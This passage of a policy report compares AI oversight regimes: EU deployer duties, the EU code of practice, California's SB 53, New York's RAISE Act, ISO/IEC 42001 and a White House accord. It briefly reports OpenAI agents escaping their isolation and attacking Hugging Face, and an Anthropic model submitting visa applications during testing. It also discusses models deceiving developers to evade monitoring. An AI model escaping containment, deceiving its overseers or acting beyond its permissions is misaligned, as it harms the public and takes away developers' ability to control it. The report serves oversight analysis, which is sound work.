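A regulator that supervises companies may also judge their paperwork, because it is easier to check that a company has appointed a risk officer than that the officer can delay a release. Boeing's safety management system met the formal requirements while employees doubted that they could safely report problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan can partly answer this objection, because they separate which companies a law covers from what those companies have to do. A regulator could select companies by their spending and still require tests of their models. This would be wise, because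 company appraisals could not replace product review in the FDA's precertification pilot.

### Europe's duties for deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to deployers as well as developers. Most of the deployers' duties concern high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit or pricing health insurance. A company that deploys AI for these uses must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the supplier about serious problems. If the company has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend its use.

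These duties closely match the four things the insurer has to be able to do. But the Act sets no minimum share of mistakes that the overseers must catch. At ETS, the employees who reviewed suspicious English tests did not fully clear anyone. Requiring a company to appoint competent reviewers is useful only if somebody checks the reviewers' results.

Home insurance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would probably not apply to the flood-cover chatbot. The insurer would still have a broader duty, which the Act calls AI literacy and which has been in force since February 2025, to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. A course would be the obvious way to comply, but the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still made more mistakes when ChatGPT gave them wrong suggestions.

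The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed dropping companies' AI literacy duty and having governments encourage AI literacy instead. A deployer should therefore check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

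### Responsibility and risk culture in the EU code

Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, to help show that they meet binding duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing these risks, overseeing that work and independently checking it, and must provide enough money, staff and access.

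They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code suggests several signs of one, including staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. Such surveys predicted injuries only weakly in older industries, so a good result would be weak evidence. Evidence that a junior employee's warning had delayed a release would be more convincing.

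### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the US. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

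The framework has to cover the company as well as its models. It must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews safety evidence before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. However, each company decides what to commit to in its framework.

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to outsiders, so a developer can use a new model internally without publishing a report about it. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

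A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because under SB 53 it is legally safer to write that they "may consider" a precaution than to commit to it. Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for this vague wording. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

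CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises an earlier draft that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but California legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

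The whistleblower provisions may therefore be the most important check. Developers may not punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions should help when employees already know something is wrong, as some did at Boeing. They would not have helped at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when the on-call staff apparently did not realise how serious the alert was.

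A Carnegie team led by Scott Singer describes the law more favourably in *Trust but Verify* (2026). In their account, California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies can verify their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies. But Singer and colleagues agree that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since contributing, one of the writers has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services. Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

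New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 but adds closer supervision. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office and must give it the names of their main owners and contact people. They must also provide internal-risk summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

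MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions. New York will have an office with more power to ask questions, but employees who want to bring it concerns may have less protection.

### Which incidents do companies have to report?

Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

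The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the part about deception could apply. OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped their isolation, but a lawyer could argue that escaping is not deceiving, or that a hacking test was designed to provoke similar behaviour.

If it did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew enough. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York will allow 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 19–20 July, so the deadlines would be about 4 August in California and 23 July under New York's rule. But if the messages staff found on 27 June had already given OpenAI good reason to believe an incident had happened, New York's rule would have required a report by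 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began, and an outside official might then have asked why the test was still running.

Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, even if both had applied in Canada then. Developers must disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death. But a user describing gun violence to a chatbot is not a critical safety incident, and the eight deaths that followed are far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

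The federal government seems to want reports of much smaller incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October 2026 to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The incident probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in either state, but a regulator could learn a lot from this sort of near miss.

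The public will learn less, because both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A deployer that no law covers can still choose to be assessed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, training, internal audits and procedures for correcting problems. A certification body assesses the organisation, usually returns every year, and reassesses it after three years.

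The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. An insurer could include the software that sorts its claims, leave out its customer chatbot, and still advertise itself as certified. Customers should therefore check which activities the certificate covers.

Even if the scope includes the chatbot, the certificate does not show that its answers are accurate. The standard requires the insurer to evaluate and manage risks, but sets no maximum error rate. In the invented assessment, staff followed their monitoring procedure but missed most of the planted errors. An auditor could confirm that they followed the procedure without discovering how few errors it caught.

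Some assessors are starting to combine the two kinds of evidence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that pairs an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, but regular testing would address a weakness of certificates that cover only procedures.

### The White House accord

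In September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor their models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

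The accord had no deadlines until December, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to the dates in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
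| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors will start up to a month before the companies must finish the standards they are supposed to be audited against. The audits also have no deadline. Even the most limited of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels takes weeks to a few months, so the board committees may have few outside findings to discuss in January.

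The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what counts as independent. Desai points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to an audit so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Two companies could then keep the same promise even though their audits differ greatly in quality.

The accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. But a company could make the commitments enforceable by writing them into its framework under California's SB 53, because breaking that framework would violate the law.

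Some members of Congress want the government to do more of the checking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals, none of which is law, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, though most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Under these proposals, the government would both supervise companies and make decisions about individual models, much as aviation regulators approve both airlines and aircraft.

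### Documents, conduct and outcomes

An assessor can check what a company writes, what its people do, or how much harm results. Most of these rules concentrate on documents, with some attention to conduct:

| Rule or standard | Documents | Conduct | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for deployers | Logs and records of who oversees the system | Whether people monitor the system and suspend it when necessary | Serious incidents |
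| EU code of practice | Safety framework and assigned responsibilities | Whether staff can raise concerns and get a response | Serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Published framework and confidential risk summaries | Whether the company follows its framework, but without routine inspections | Critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, plus details of owners | Much the same, with a dedicated office to ask questions | Critical safety incidents |
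| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments and audit records | Whether staff follow the procedures that the auditor samples | No required result |
| White House accord | Plans and internal standards | Whether controls work, as judged by an auditor the company hires | No required result |

It is too early to know whether the newest of these measures reduce harm. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, the RAISE Act had not started, and the accord's first deadlines had not passed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect, so the law did not prevent every serious failure, but nobody knows how many would have happened without it.

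Waiting may not settle the question for developers. The same few companies operate in both California and New York, so researchers cannot compare a regulated group with an unregulated one. They also cannot rely on the number of reported incidents, which may rise simply because companies have to report them.

Deployers would be easier to study because there are thousands of them. A certification body with a waiting list for ISO/IEC 42001 could randomly choose which applicants to assess first. Researchers could then compare how well the assessed companies and those still waiting caught planted errors. Simply comparing companies with and without certificates would be misleading, since careful companies are probably more likely to apply.
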